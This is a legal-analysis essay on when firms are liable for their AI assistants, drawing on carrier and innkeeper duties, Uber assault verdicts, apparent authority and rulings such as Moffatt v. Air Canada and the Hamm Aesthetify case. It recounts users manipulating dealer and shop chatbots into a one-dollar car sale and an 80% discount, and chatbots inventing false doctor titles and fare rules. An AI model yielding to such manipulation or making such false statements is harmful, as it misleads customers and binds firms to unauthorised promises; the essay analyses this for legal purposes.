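A casino near Los Angeles ran a free shuttle bus, and a woman waiting for it broke her hip when a crowd rushed to board. Samuels (2016), in *Transporting Guests Can Expose Hotels to Liability*, reports that in 2016 an appeals court let her argue that the casino was a carrier, even though transport was not its main business. The court considered whether the casino regularly offered rides to the public and advertised them. It counted the shuttle as a service for reward because the shuttle brought in people who then lost money gambling. A free booking assistant also makes money for its operator by bringing in customers, although it does not carry anybody.

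Samuels, a lawyer who represents hotels, advised them to train shuttle drivers, write boarding procedures, choose fixed stops and sometimes send a second employee. His advice shows how a ruling can lead to specific proposals for spending on safety, but it doesn't show how many hotels followed them.

The American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law influence courts but do not bind them, included several of these relationships in section 40 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2012). The section covers carriers and passengers, innkeepers and guests, landlords and tenants, schools and students, businesses open to the public and their visitors, certain duties of employers, and custodians and the people they hold. Courts may add other relationships to the list. The stronger party must use reasonable care against risks that arise within the relationship. As Hurwitz explains,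 these include risks from other people and from the endangered person's own conduct.

### Guests who are drunk or suicidal

Two hotel cases tested how far this protective duty goes when a guest is vulnerable. Early one morning in March 2007, security guards at a Westin hotel in Denver evicted Jillian Groh and her friends after a dispute about noise. The friends told the guards they were too drunk to drive. One asked to wait in the lobby for a taxi because it was freezing outside, but a guard blocked the door and swore at him. Seven people got into Groh's car, and the drunk driver hit another vehicle about fifteen miles away. One passenger died, and Groh suffered severe brain injuries.

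In *Westin Operator, LLC v. Groh* (2015), the hotel argued that it owed Groh no duty once it had lawfully evicted her. The Colorado Supreme Court rejected that argument, with two judges dissenting. It held that a hotel must use reasonable care during an eviction and must not put an intoxicated guest out into a foreseeably dangerous environment. The danger depends on the guest's condition, the time, the surroundings and the weather. The court left it to a jury to decide whether the Westin had been careless. The evidence in the hotel's favor included security footage of taxis nearby at other times that night and the fact that Groh's brother had told her to call one.

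The claim in *Groh* was that a hotel's actions made a guest's situation worse, while the family in the Massachusetts case complained mainly that the motel did too little. Michael Bonafini checked into a Motel 6 in March 2015. On each of the next two days, his mother went to the motel, told staff that he was at risk of suicide and asked for his room number. Staff refused but telephoned his room. The first time, he said he did not want to be disturbed, and the second time he hung up. His wife also sought help the following morning, and at noon staff entered the room and found him dead.

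The Massachusetts appeals court dismissed the family's claim in 2022. According to the trade publication Insurance Journal, the judges accepted that innkeepers may have to protect guests from intruders, other guests and arsonists, but they distinguished hotels from hospitals, prisons and universities, which have more custody over the people in their care, usually for longer. Even those institutions have a duty to prevent suicide only when they actually know of a recent attempt or a stated plan or intention. The family had not told the motel of either.

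The court held only that no such duty arose on these facts, so an innkeeper might still have one in other circumstances. Its emphasis on actual knowledge also bears on the suicide claims against chatbot makers, because a user may type a suicide plan into the chat. But a rule that depends on what a firm knows could discourage it from looking, as Lior fears for AI companies.

### Is Uber a carrier?

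Ride-hailing companies have long described themselves as technology platforms that connect passengers with independent drivers. More than 3,100 people have sued Uber in a combined federal proceeding over alleged sexual assaults by drivers. The companies' defence is that someone else performed the service badly, and the deployer of an AI assistant might say the same of the assistant.

On 5 February 2026, a federal jury in Arizona ordered Uber to pay $8.5 million to Jaylynn Dean, who said a driver had raped her in 2023. The jury found that the driver was Uber's apparent agent, meaning that Uber had led passengers to believe he was acting for the company. Dean's lawyers had argued that the app should have required dashboard cameras or let women request female drivers (Bloomberg Law, *Uber Trial Loss Shows Competing Liability Paths in Assault Suits*), but the jury did not find Uber negligent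 or its safety systems defective (Grantham-Philips and Golden, 2026, *Uber ordered to pay $8.5 million after being found liable*). Uber's safety spending may have helped it defeat those claims, but it was still held liable for the driver's actions.

Uber said it would appeal, and the verdict does not bind the other cases. A California state jury had cleared the company in a similar case in 2025. The next federal plaintiff, whose case arose in North Carolina, dropped her negligence and product-defect claims and her request for punitive damages. Bloomberg Law's *Uber Assault Plaintiff Drops Negligence Claim in Second Trial* (2026) reports that she relied only on the claim that Uber was a common carrier.

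In April 2026, Judge Charles Breyer ruled that Uber was a common carrier. Top Class Actions (2026) reports that he pointed to Uber's advertising and its control over fares, matching, payments and safety measures. He held that Uber had a non-delegable duty, which a firm cannot escape by hiring a contractor. If a company deploying an AI assistant had such a duty, it could not avoid liability by blaming the model's developer.

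Because of that ruling, the jury only had to decide whether the attack happened. *Uber hit with $5,000 jury verdict for driver's creepy behavior* (McAvoy, 2026) reports that the jury awarded the passenger $5,000 after finding that the driver had grabbed her thigh. The trial took four days. Carrier status made the case much simpler, but it also meant that the jury did not need to examine whether Uber's precautions were adequate.

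Uber signalled in May that it would appeal this verdict too. It settled the third scheduled federal test case, brought by a Texas woman, just before opening statements, according to Law360's *Uber Settles Bellwether In Sex Assault MDL Before Trial*. Consumer Notice's *Uber Sexual Assault Lawsuit Reaches Settlement Ahead of Trial* (2026) reported the settlement in early October.

An arbitration in California dealt with facts closer to Groh's. In 2023 an Uber driver collected two women from a bar and stopped beside a freeway when one began vomiting. While the driver argued with her, her companion, 23-year-old Emily Normandin-Parker, wandered drunk into traffic and died. Uber relied on Proposition 22, a voter-approved state law that classifies its drivers as independent contractors. *Uber ordered to pay $40 million after stranded passenger killed on highway* (Sumagaysay, 2026) reports that the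 arbitrator found nothing in the main voter materials about removing Uber's liability for its drivers. He awarded Normandin-Parker's parents $20 million each. Uber disagrees with the decision.

The effect of these disputes on safety spending is unclear. Uber counted 5,981 reported sexual assaults in 2017 and 2018 and 2,717 in 2021 and 2022, but that fall came before any jury had held it liable for an assault. In the complaint summarised in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 17* (2024), the plaintiffs allege that Uber knew cameras in cars would deter assaults but did not require them, partly because doing so could weaken its argument that drivers were contractors. If that is true, basing liability on control can lead a firm to exercise less control. A deployer might similarly avoid supervising an AI assistant closely if doing so made the deployer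 liable for the assistant's mistakes.

### Home-sharing and the small host

Airbnb raises the question of whether amateur hosts should owe an innkeeper's duties. *iTenant*, a 2017 article in the *William & Mary Law Review*, describes Cory Tschogl, who let her San Francisco apartment for 44 days. Her guest stopped paying after 30 days. By then California law treated him as a tenant, and she could remove him only through a slow and expensive court process. New York courts have also treated hosts as landlords.

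The article proposes treating hosts as very small hotels. They would have to protect guests from known hazards and could evict them as hotels do, but would be exempt from much of the regulation professional hotels face. This resembles the old distinction between a common innkeeper and a householder who occasionally let a room. For AI assistants, the proposal would support requiring less of a family guesthouse that buys a ready-made assistant than of an international chain that designs its own.

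### What a new trade would inherit

Courts have extended these duties to new businesses that resembled old ones in some practical respect, such as a landlord's control of the hallways or Uber's control of the ride. A hotel already owes its guests an innkeeper's duties, so a court could apply them to what the hotel's AI assistant does without creating a new category. A bank or an online shop would need a new analogy, and the bumper-car case suggests that the firm could resist it by showing that customers kept control and could check the assistant's answers themselves.

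Legislatures can also prevent courts from extending these duties. Judge Breyer noted that Florida and Texas had expressly exempted ride-hailing companies from carrier liability, while North Carolina had not. Deployers operating nationally might therefore face rules that vary by state, and would have reason to lobby for exemptions as well as to improve their assistants.

The modern extensions concern people who suffered physical harm, and section 40 belongs to a volume on physical and emotional harm. These extensions give some support to a claim that a hotel's assistant ignored a guest's obvious danger, but very little to a customer who only lost money because of a wrong answer. That customer will usually do better to argue that the firm must keep the assistant's promise.

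## When a firm is bound by what its assistant promises

A firm that deals with customers through a clerk usually has to keep the clerk's promises, even some it never wanted him to make. This duty comes largely from the doctrine of apparent authority. The doctrine could help customers who have lost only money, because they don't have to prove carelessness.

### What the customer must show

Barnes (2021) dates the doctrine to the nineteenth century and quotes an 1891 explanation by Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a US Supreme Court judge. Holmes wrote that a firm employing an agent naturally leads the public to think it has given him certain powers. A hotel that puts a clerk behind its front desk has in effect told guests that he can rent them a room. Even if the manager has privately forbidden the clerk to rent out the top-floor suite, a guest who books it can hold the hotel to the booking.

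Section 2.03 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, gives the modern definition of apparent authority. The principal (here the hotel) must make a manifestation, meaning words or conduct that convey something about the clerk's powers. The guest must reasonably believe that the clerk has authority, and her belief must be "traceable to the principal's manifestations". A friend's assurance that the clerk could give discounts is therefore not enough.

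A clerk cannot give himself authority by claiming to have it. The New York State Bar Association (2020) explains that proof of an agent's authority must come from the principal's words or conduct, and that a customer must make reasonable efforts to find out how far that authority extends. For example, a guest need not ask whether a clerk has authority to confirm a room, but she should ask whether he has authority to sell the hotel.

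Some courts also require proof that the customer lost something by relying on the appearance of authority. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Apparent Agency*, written for federal courts in the western United States, includes this requirement. Once the customer has met it, the firm is liable as if it had authorised the acts itself.

Section 7.08 of the *Restatement* makes a firm vicariously liable when an agent uses apparent authority to commit a tort while dealing with a customer, for example by lying about what he is selling. A federal jury applied a similar idea in an assault case when it found that an Uber driver was the company's apparent agent.

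A firm may also be bound under a related rule, estoppel. According to Open Casebook's *Estoppel*, this can happen if the firm intentionally or carelessly caused a customer to believe that someone had authority, or if it knew about the mistaken belief and took no reasonable steps to correct it. A deployer that reads its assistant's conversations and notices an unauthorised promise would therefore have good reason to write to the customer quickly. A deployer that never reads them may not know about the mistaken belief, but a customer could still argue that it carelessly caused it.

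### Software as an agent or an instrument

Judges developed these rules for dealings between people. Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook on agency, states that a machine or computer program "cannot be an agent", even when it acts as an intermediary. One difficulty is that actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes the firm wants, and it is unclear what it would mean for software to reasonably believe something. Apparent authority is easier to apply to software because it depends on the customer's belief, as Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) notes.

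Other parts of agency law have no obvious equivalent for software. A person who wrongly claims to have authority is normally liable to the customer for the resulting loss. A firm that must honour an employee's unauthorised promise may be able to recover the cost from him, and can dismiss him. Nobody can sue an assistant, and although the deployer may have a claim against the developer, that usually depends on the contract between them.

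Courts have mostly treated machines as instruments of the firms that use them. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), an insurer's computer had reinstated a driver's lapsed policy from a date before his accident. State Farm argued that the reinstatement was a mistake, but the federal appeals court held the company to it. The court reasoned that a computer follows the information and directions people give it, so the errors belonged to State Farm's staff, even though an "unimaginative mechanical device" had processed the policy.

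The English Court of Appeal dealt with a simpler machine in *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971). Francis Thornton drove up to a London car park, where a machine issued him a ticket. Small print on the ticket referred to conditions posted inside, which excluded the owner's liability for injuries to customers. Thornton was later injured there. Lord Denning reasoned that the owner had made an offer by setting up the machine, and that Thornton had accepted it by driving in. In his view, the ticket came too late to add terms, because a customer cannot negotiate with a ticket machine. The other two judges also ruled for Thornton, because the owner had not done enough to draw his attention to such an unusual condition.

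American legislatures later confirmed that software can take part in making a contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, calls such software an "electronic agent". Under section 14, a person and an electronic agent can form a contract even if nobody at the firm reviewed what the software did. A federal statute of 2000 has a similar rule, which applies only if the software's action is legally attributable to the firm. Despite the name, the model law's drafters thought of an electronic agent as a tool. They added in their commentary that programs might one day act autonomously and that courts might then have to reconsider the rules.

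These statutes leave ordinary contract law to decide what the parties agreed. A landlord could not escape a rent agreement just because software wrote the email, but the tenant would still have to show that the email contained a binding promise.

The instrument approach can also be more generous to customers than agency law. Under agency law, a clerk's email claiming power to reduce the rent does not establish apparent authority, because the claim comes from the clerk and not from the landlord. If an assistant is only an instrument, its email is the landlord's own statement, so the tenant does not need to show apparent authority. The landlord's best remaining defence is that no reasonable person would have taken the email as a serious promise.

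The owner of the car park had chosen every term before Thornton arrived, but a language model composes its answers during the conversation, so a deployer may be bound by terms that no employee wrote or approved. The deployer still chose to let the model write to customers, and could have chosen software that sends only approved wording.

### When the software makes a mistake

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered contracts that software had made on terms no human trader would have accepted. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded through an automated program. In April 2017 a failure in Quoine's systems cut off its market prices and caused the platform to close out some customers' positions. With too little market data, B2C2's program used a fallback price its programmer had set and sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine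 reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Contract law often lets a party escape a deal if it made a serious mistake about the terms and the other side knew. In *Hartog v Colin and Shields* (1939), a seller quoted a price for hare skins by the pound when it meant by the piece. The buyer must have realised this, so the court would not enforce the sale. Neither program in *Quoine* could have such knowledge, so the majority looked at what the programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had not designed it to exploit other people's mistakes, so the trades stood.

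Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on seeing those prices, and would have allowed Quoine to cancel the trades.

The majority relied on these programs being deterministic, meaning that they always produced the same output from the same input. Its test would be hard to apply to a language model, because the people who trained it may not know what offers it will make. When a human customer deals with a firm's assistant, the court can ask what the customer knew. This is harder if the customer's own AI agent negotiates with the assistant. Lord Mance's approach seems more workable there, since judges could assess the deal itself without reconstructing what the developers were thinking.

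### A rent extension in Raleigh

A dispute in North Carolina in November 2026 shows how apparent authority might apply to a more ordinary message. Laura Mack owed $3,934.17 in rent to Colony Townhome Apartments in Raleigh. On 8 November she received an email asking when she could pay, and she proposed the end of the month. The reply was "Paying on November 30, the last day of the month, works". Mack received an eviction notice on 16 November, tried unsuccessfully to stop the eviction at the county courthouse, and lost her home three days after the notice. This timeline comes from the Substack writer DRMahfouz (2026), in *Woman Evicted After Landlord’s AI Assistant Allegedly Said She Could Delay $3,934*, and is based on reports by the broadcaster WRAL, which saw the emails.

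Mack says that a leasing-office employee then told her the emails had come from Olivia, the complex's AI assistant, which had granted the extension by mistake. According to DRMahfouz, Colony had not publicly confirmed this.

Mack has good evidence of a manifestation. *Landlord’s AI Makes Rent Deal With Woman, Actual Landlord Breaks Deal* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the complex told residents its new AI agent could handle questions about rent and maintenance. The emails were signed "Colony Townhome Apartments" and mentioned a hole in Mack's bathroom ceiling. Colony could argue that answering questions about rent does not include changing when it is due, but the assistant asked her to choose a date, which would make little sense if it had no power to agree to one.

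Her belief was also fairly reasonable, at least about the power to set a payment date. Landlords often agree to wait a few weeks, and leasing offices often handle these requests. Mack thought a person in the office was writing the emails because they carried no AI label. The complex had told residents that the assistant dealt with rent, so this mistake matters less than it otherwise would. A label might have made her more cautious, but it would not have shown that the assistant lacked authority.

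Her belief is also strongly linked to the landlord's conduct. She relied on the signature and on personal details that the assistant could mention only because someone had given it access to her records.

Colony's better argument concerns what the email promised. Its spokesperson said on 24 November that Mack already had notice of the pending eviction and that a payment arrangement "would not change the court-ordered lockout" (Miraflor, 2026, *How did a North Carolina tenant get evicted because of AI?*). In North Carolina, a landlord first obtains a judgment for possession and then applies for a writ that authorises the sheriff to remove the tenant (Crenshaw, *After the Storm*). A magistrate's decision becomes final unless someone appeals within ten days, after which the sheriff writes to the tenant with a date for leaving (City of Raleigh, *Evictions and Foreclosures*). If the notice of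 16 November was the sheriff's letter, the magistrate had probably ruled by about 6 November, two days before the email exchange.

On that timing, Mack would need to show that the email promised to delay the lockout as well as to accept late payment. She thought it gave her until 30 November to pay or find another home, according to Bored Panda's *Woman Gets Evicted Despite Having Written Confirmation Of Rent Extension* (2026). That reading is natural because few tenants would expect to lose their home eleven days before an agreed payment date. Colony could reply that landlords often collect arrears from tenants who have already left, and that a tenant who knew about a court order should have asked whether the email suspended it.

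Contract law creates another obstacle. A promise to wait for money that is already due may not be binding, because the tenant gives nothing new in return. Courts sometimes make an exception when the tenant reasonably relied on the promise. Mack might argue that without it she would have borrowed the money, looked for another home or, if there was still time, appealed against the magistrate's decision.

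Hill (2026) reported in *Woman Evicted Due To Rent Agreement Made By AI Chatbot* on 2 December that Mack was still fighting the eviction. No reported ruling has settled whether the email bound the landlord. If she wins, she may recover more than the value of eleven days' housing. Crenshaw writes in *Eviction Edition* that wrongfully evicted tenants in North Carolina can recover their home or damages, and that the state's law against unfair business practices may allow them three times their losses. The court order would make it harder for Mack to prove that her eviction was wrongful.

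State senator Jim Burgin told WRAL that the landlord should have reviewed its documents before evicting the tenant. The likely precaution was to have an employee search for recent emails from each tenant before a lockout, which would have turned up the exchange in a few minutes. Burgin has tried for three years to pass a bill requiring firms to tell people when they are dealing with AI, but he said that notification and liability were separate issues.

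### Offers that customers should doubt

The promise to Mack was modest, and she had not tricked the assistant into making it. In other well-known disputes, customers wanted to see how much an assistant would give away.

In December 2023 Chris Bakke, a technology executive, told the website chatbot of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, to agree with everything he wrote and to describe each reply as a legally binding offer. He then asked for a new Chevrolet Tahoe, a large SUV, and said his maximum budget was one dollar. The chatbot agreed. Bakke never got the car, and the dealer took the chatbot offline.

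The dealer made some kind of manifestation by putting the chatbot on its own website. But Bakke could not reasonably have believed that the dealer wanted to sell a car worth tens of thousands of dollars for one dollar. He had also written the words about a binding offer himself, so he could not trace them to the dealer. The rule on mistake would lead to the same result.

A British case from early 2026 is a little closer, though it is known only from a Reddit post. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes how a customer reportedly spent an hour persuading a small business's chatbot to create a discount and keep increasing it, until the chatbot issued a code for 80% off. The ordering system rejected the code, so the customer paid a deposit on an order worth more than £8,000 and typed the code into the comments box. The owner refunded the deposit and cancelled the order.

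Shops sometimes offer 80% off, and a customer who had just been given this code might reasonably have relied on it. The hour of persuasion makes reasonable reliance much harder to argue, because it suggests the customer knew the business had not planned the discount. The ordering system's rejection of the code gave the customer another reason to check with the owner. Hinojosa, who generally favours holding firms to their chatbots' promises, accepts that the customer's conduct made this case simpler.

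In June 2026 a car dealer revoked its chatbot's offer to buy back a car. A price for a used car is less obviously absurd than a one-dollar Tahoe, so the customer would have a better argument that their belief in the offer was reasonable. But dealers usually inspect a car before settling on a price, so customers have some reason to treat an earlier figure as provisional. A firm can also generally withdraw an offer until the customer accepts it, even if whoever made the offer had full authority. If the customer had already accepted, the dealer would need to show that the chatbot lacked apparent authority or that the price was an obvious mistake.

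These disputes suggest that apparent authority would not force firms to honour every strange promise a user can get an assistant to write. Customers have the strongest claims when they asked an ordinary question and received a plausible answer. This limits what firms could lose from deliberate manipulation, though they would still have to pay staff and lawyers to deal with it.

### Notices, spending limits and confirmation steps

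A disclaimer can defeat apparent authority because it is also a statement by the firm. Its effect depends on whether the customer saw it in time and whether it addressed the promise in question. A notice that an assistant "may make mistakes" does little to help a tenant decide whether to trust a payment date. If the email began by stating that only the property manager can change a rent deadline, the tenant would find it much harder to claim that she reasonably believed the assistant could.

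The notice also has to come before the customer commits herself, as *Thornton* shows. A warning in terms that appear after payment would probably be too late. Nineteenth-century carriers had the same problem with the notices in their offices.

Hinojosa argues that courts should never let firms rely on boilerplate disclaimers. In her view, a firm that presents a chatbot as its official customer service should not also be able to tell customers to ignore it. Her argument goes too far if it covers every disclaimer, because the doctrine depends on everything the firm has conveyed to the customer. It is persuasive for vague notices, which the firm's own conduct contradicts. For example, a hotel that removes its telephone number from its website and directs all questions to an assistant has given guests a strong reason to rely on the answers.

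How well a discount limit protects a firm depends on where the firm puts it. Customers cannot see an instruction telling the model never to offer more than 10% off, so it does not affect what they reasonably believe, and a persistent user may get the model to break it. A rule in the checkout software that rejects larger discounts prevents most losses whatever the model writes, and the rejection warns the customer that something is wrong. Publishing the limit protects the firm further, because a customer who has read it cannot reasonably rely on a bigger offer.

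A confirmation step gives both sides a chance to notice an error. Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act already encourages firms to include one, because a person who makes a mistake while dealing with a firm's software can often cancel the mistake's effect if the software gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. A confirmation page can also state that nothing the assistant wrote is final until the customer and the firm have approved the same terms.

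But the page has to include the point that matters to the customer. If the hotel's page listed the dates and the price but not step-free access, the guest in a wheelchair would have no reason to doubt what the assistant had told her. The hotel could note there that a clerk had not yet confirmed access, and then have a clerk confirm it. For a rent extension, the assistant could reply that it had passed on the request and that the manager would answer by a given day.

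Some of these measures cost much less than improving the assistant. A deployer can write a clear disclaimer in an afternoon. If that is enough to avoid liability, apparent authority gives the deployer little reason to pay for more testing or a more reliable model. An innkeeper in Missouri, by contrast, must repair a dangerous condition even after warning guests about it.

### Promises without a standard of care

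Hinojosa expects apparent authority to make firms improve their chatbots' accuracy and keep people reviewing the chatbots' work. She considers the objection that firms might adopt the technology more slowly or spend too much on compliance, and replies that innovation should not depend on shifting costs to consumers. Her prediction about the direction of the incentive is reasonable, but she offers no evidence of how strong it would be. The doctrine also encourages only some kinds of improvement.

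The rule that a firm is bound by its assistant's promises applies most easily to commitments such as a discount, a refund or a payment date. A deployer can reduce its exposure by limiting the assistant's power to make such commitments, without making its other answers any more truthful. An assistant that could never promise a refund might still misdescribe a customer's legal rights or fail to respond properly to someone in distress, and neither failure need involve an enforceable promise.

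Even a direct answer to a customer's question may not count as a promise. When a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's wrong answer about bereavement fares, it relied on negligent misrepresentation. The hotel guest might argue that step-free access was a term of her booking. If a court agreed, the hotel could owe her the cost of the taxi and the more expensive room. If the assistant had instead wrongly told her that a nearby museum had a lift, she would struggle to show that the hotel had promised anything about the museum.

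Section 7.08 covers false statements as well as promises, but it applies only when the agent has committed a tort. An assistant cannot commit a tort, so a customer would usually have to prove that the deployer itself was careless, or persuade the court to judge the assistant's words as if an employee had written them.

Apparent authority also treats careful and careless deployers alike. If a landlord's assistant promised a tenant a plausible extension, the landlord would be bound whether it had tested the assistant on thousands of rent questions or on none. As with vicarious liability, testing saves money only by reducing the number of such promises. Conversely, a dealer whose chatbot agrees to sell cars for a dollar may owe nothing because the error is so obvious, even though the chatbot is plainly unfit for its job.

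The developer of the model behind a landlord's leasing assistant has normally told tenants nothing about what the assistant can agree to, so they have no basis for holding the developer to the assistant's promise. The developer would bear part of the cost only if the landlord had negotiated a right to compensation from it, or if landlords began choosing models that made fewer unauthorised commitments.

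## Rulings and rules on assistants that mislead customers

An AI assistant's wrong answer often contains no promise, so a customer who loses money by trusting it usually has to argue that the firm misled them. Few such disputes have produced a written ruling. The two most relevant rulings come from a small-claims tribunal in Canada and an appeal court in Germany, and the deployer lost both cases. California has passed two laws on the subject, and New York City has proposed a rule.

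### Air Canada and the bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the date on the ticket. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the website, where the airline said it did not accept applications after travel.

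Moffatt bought a ticket for the next day and, later that week, a ticket home. Air Canada refused the refund. In February 2023 Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's reply, and an employee admitted it contained "misleading words". The employee also pointed out the link and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

Christopher Rivers, a member of the Civil Resolution Tribunal, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) alone, from the documents and without a hearing. Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal claim, so Rivers determined that the complaint was one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and that this reliance caused a loss.

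Rivers found that the ordinary relationship between a company and its customer gave Air Canada a duty to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate and not misleading. On reliance, he saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the website was right and another wrong. He also accepted that Moffatt would not have paid full price to fly at such short notice.

Rivers's finding of negligence is the least developed part of the decision. Air Canada gave him no information about what kind of chatbot it used. It argued only that the correct policy was elsewhere on the website, and Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why customers should check one page against another. He therefore never had to consider how much testing would have been enough. Because the standard he applied was reasonable care, an airline that produced test results and a log of corrected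 errors might have had a better defence.

Air Canada also argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers said this suggested, in effect, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the submission remarkable. He wrote that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. A further defence based on the airline's contract terms failed because the airline did not send Rivers the terms.

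The tribunal member awarded Moffatt C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 for tribunal fees. The damages were the difference between what Moffatt paid and the bereavement fare. They should have been C$670.88, but the itemised figures contain two C$10 errors, both in the airline's favour. Moffatt would have received roughly the same damages if apparent authority had bound the airline to the chatbot's offer of a refund.

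Air Canada is a common carrier, yet Rivers applied the ordinary standard of reasonable care. The decision records no request for a stricter standard, and a carrier's special duties would have been hard to apply to a passenger who had lost only money. Rivers relied on a relationship that an online shop also has with its customers. His decision therefore does not support applying a carrier's standard to AI assistants. It is some evidence that a misled customer can win without one, at least against a company that defends itself as poorly as Air Canada did.

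### Dr Rick, Dr Nick and the specialist titles

Aesthetify, a company in Recklinghausen, Germany, sells cosmetic treatments such as Botox injections. Its managing directors, known as Dr Rick and Dr Nick, have their own reality show, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). Both are doctors, but neither is a *Facharzt*, a specialist who has completed recognised further training and passed an examination.

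On 3 April 2025 someone asked the chatbot on Aesthetify's website whether the two men were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and it said yes. When asked which specialist title they held, it said they were specialists in aesthetic medicine, and in a third answer it called them specialists in aesthetic treatments. Germany has no specialist title in either aesthetic medicine or aesthetic treatments. The chatbot ended all three answers by offering to book an appointment.

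A consumer association sent the company a warning a week later. Aesthetify switched the chatbot off and had two changes made: an instruction in its prompt (the standing text that guides the model's replies) to respond neutrally to any question containing the word *Facharzt*, and a filter to remove the word from its output. The company admitted the mistake but refused to pay the association's €260 costs or to sign an undertaking, backed by a penalty, not to repeat the mistake.

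The association sued under Germany's law against unfair competition, which prohibits misleading commercial conduct. It did not have to find a patient who had believed the chatbot, whereas a claim under the EU's rules on defective products would need someone who had suffered damage. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm normally hears appeals, but the law firm Härting explains that a German statute sends consumer injunction claims like this one straight to such courts. The court ruled for the association on every point on 12 May 2026 (case 4 UKl 3/25).

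Aesthetify mainly argued that the answers were not its own conduct, because the chatbot worked autonomously from statistical probabilities and no person had decided on any particular reply. The judges accepted for the sake of argument that nobody at the company had controlled the individual answers. They still held that Aesthetify had acted through the chatbot, because it had chosen to put it on its website and could influence how it communicated. They took the quick repair as evidence of that influence, since Aesthetify could stop the false answers with a prompt and a filter and so evidently had enough control over them.

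The Hamm judges relied on a 2021 decision by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which had treated a contract assembled by software from a customer's answers as the act of the company behind the software. They acknowledged that people had written that software's blocks of text in advance, while a language model may compose its own. They thought this difference did not matter, because neither system needed a human decision for each customer. American judges took the same approach to State Farm's computer in 1972, and the Hamm court extended it to a system whose output the company could not fully explain.

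Aesthetify also argued that an outside firm had built and trained the chatbot using only Aesthetify's own web pages and lists of common questions, none of which contained the false titles. The court held Aesthetify responsible for its contractor as well as for the software. The company also could not rely on the more lenient rules for businesses such as online marketplaces, which have to take reasonable steps against other people's violations, because the chatbot was not another person.

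The judges added that Aesthetify would have lost even under those rules. People considering cosmetic surgery obviously want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, and the company advertised the specialist titles of other doctors who worked for it. It should therefore have expected the question and realised that the chatbot might invent an answer. The court said that health businesses must meet particularly strict requirements because their mistakes can have serious consequences. This was the only suggestion of a heightened standard in either case, and it applied to a beauty clinic rather than the airline, which owed ordinary care.

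This reasoning relies partly on hindsight. The judges inferred from the easy repair in April 2025 that Aesthetify could reasonably have taken the same step before launch. But a filter for one word is easy to write once somebody has complained about that word. Hurwitz raised a similar objection in the Arizona bus case. The Hamm court partly answered this objection by also asking whether the question was predictable. A clinic cannot test everything, but it can list the twenty things that patients most want to know and test the answers.

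Using a repair as evidence against the firm that made it could also discourage repairs. American federal courts generally exclude such evidence when a claimant offers it to prove negligence, but they can admit it to show that the defendant had control if the defendant disputes that. Under that rule, an American judge could have admitted evidence of Aesthetify's filter to show control, but not to prove negligence.

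Finally, Aesthetify argued that the public knows AI makes mistakes, and that patients would check the doctors' profiles on the website, which were correct. The court replied that people have no general habit of checking. It said many consumers particularly trust an answer from a computer because they think machines make fewer errors than people, and that Aesthetify would hardly have installed the chatbot if it expected customers to distrust it. The judges cited no study of how customers behave, but their last point is persuasive without one, because a firm that offers an assistant to answer questions invites people to rely on it.

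### What the German order requires

The court granted an injunction and awarded the €260 in costs, with interest, but no damages. If Aesthetify culpably repeats any of the three statements, it faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, and a court could order its directors detained if the company did not pay. These potential penalties are far more severe than the C$812 Air Canada had to pay, but they apply to a much narrower set of mistakes. The keyword filter Aesthetify already had is probably the cheapest way to comply, but it would not stop the chatbot from exaggerating the doctors' experience in other words or giving a patient bad advice about a treatment.

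Lawyers have drawn different practical lessons from the case. Härting stresses responding quickly to complaints, reasoning that a company can hardly foresee everything an AI assistant will say and may learn of a violation only from the faulty answer. DLA Piper recommends testing, monitoring and auditing, especially in fields such as health care and finance. A deployer that followed only Härting's advice would spend much more on handling complaints than on alignment work.

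The judges left open whether a company is also responsible for a false answer that a user provoked with a slanted question. They did not think the questions to Aesthetify's chatbot were slanted, although one invited a simple yes. The issue will matter for language models that tend to agree with users, because an anxious customer may phrase a question in the hope of a particular answer. Firms would have less reason to train or test their assistants against that tendency if the law excused them whenever the user had hinted at the answer.

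Because the legal question was new, the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. DLA Piper reported in June 2026 that the case was still on appeal.

### How much weight two small cases can bear

Courts elsewhere do not have to follow either decision. Still, the two deployers made similar arguments under different legal systems, and both decision-makers attributed the assistant's words to the firm. DLA Piper suggests that courts may be moving towards holding companies "effectively" strictly liable for what their website chatbots say. This description fits the Hamm injunction fairly well, since the court's main reasoning did not depend on carelessness. It goes too far for *Moffatt*, in which the tribunal required negligence and the airline offered almost nothing to rebut it.

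Both errors were unusually easy to prove because Air Canada's own web page contradicted its chatbot and Aesthetify admitted that the titles were false. Neither firm claimed to have tested its chatbot thoroughly, so the cases leave open whether a careful deployer would be liable. The rulings also do not address how to divide a loss between deployer and developer, because the companies that trained the underlying software were not defendants.

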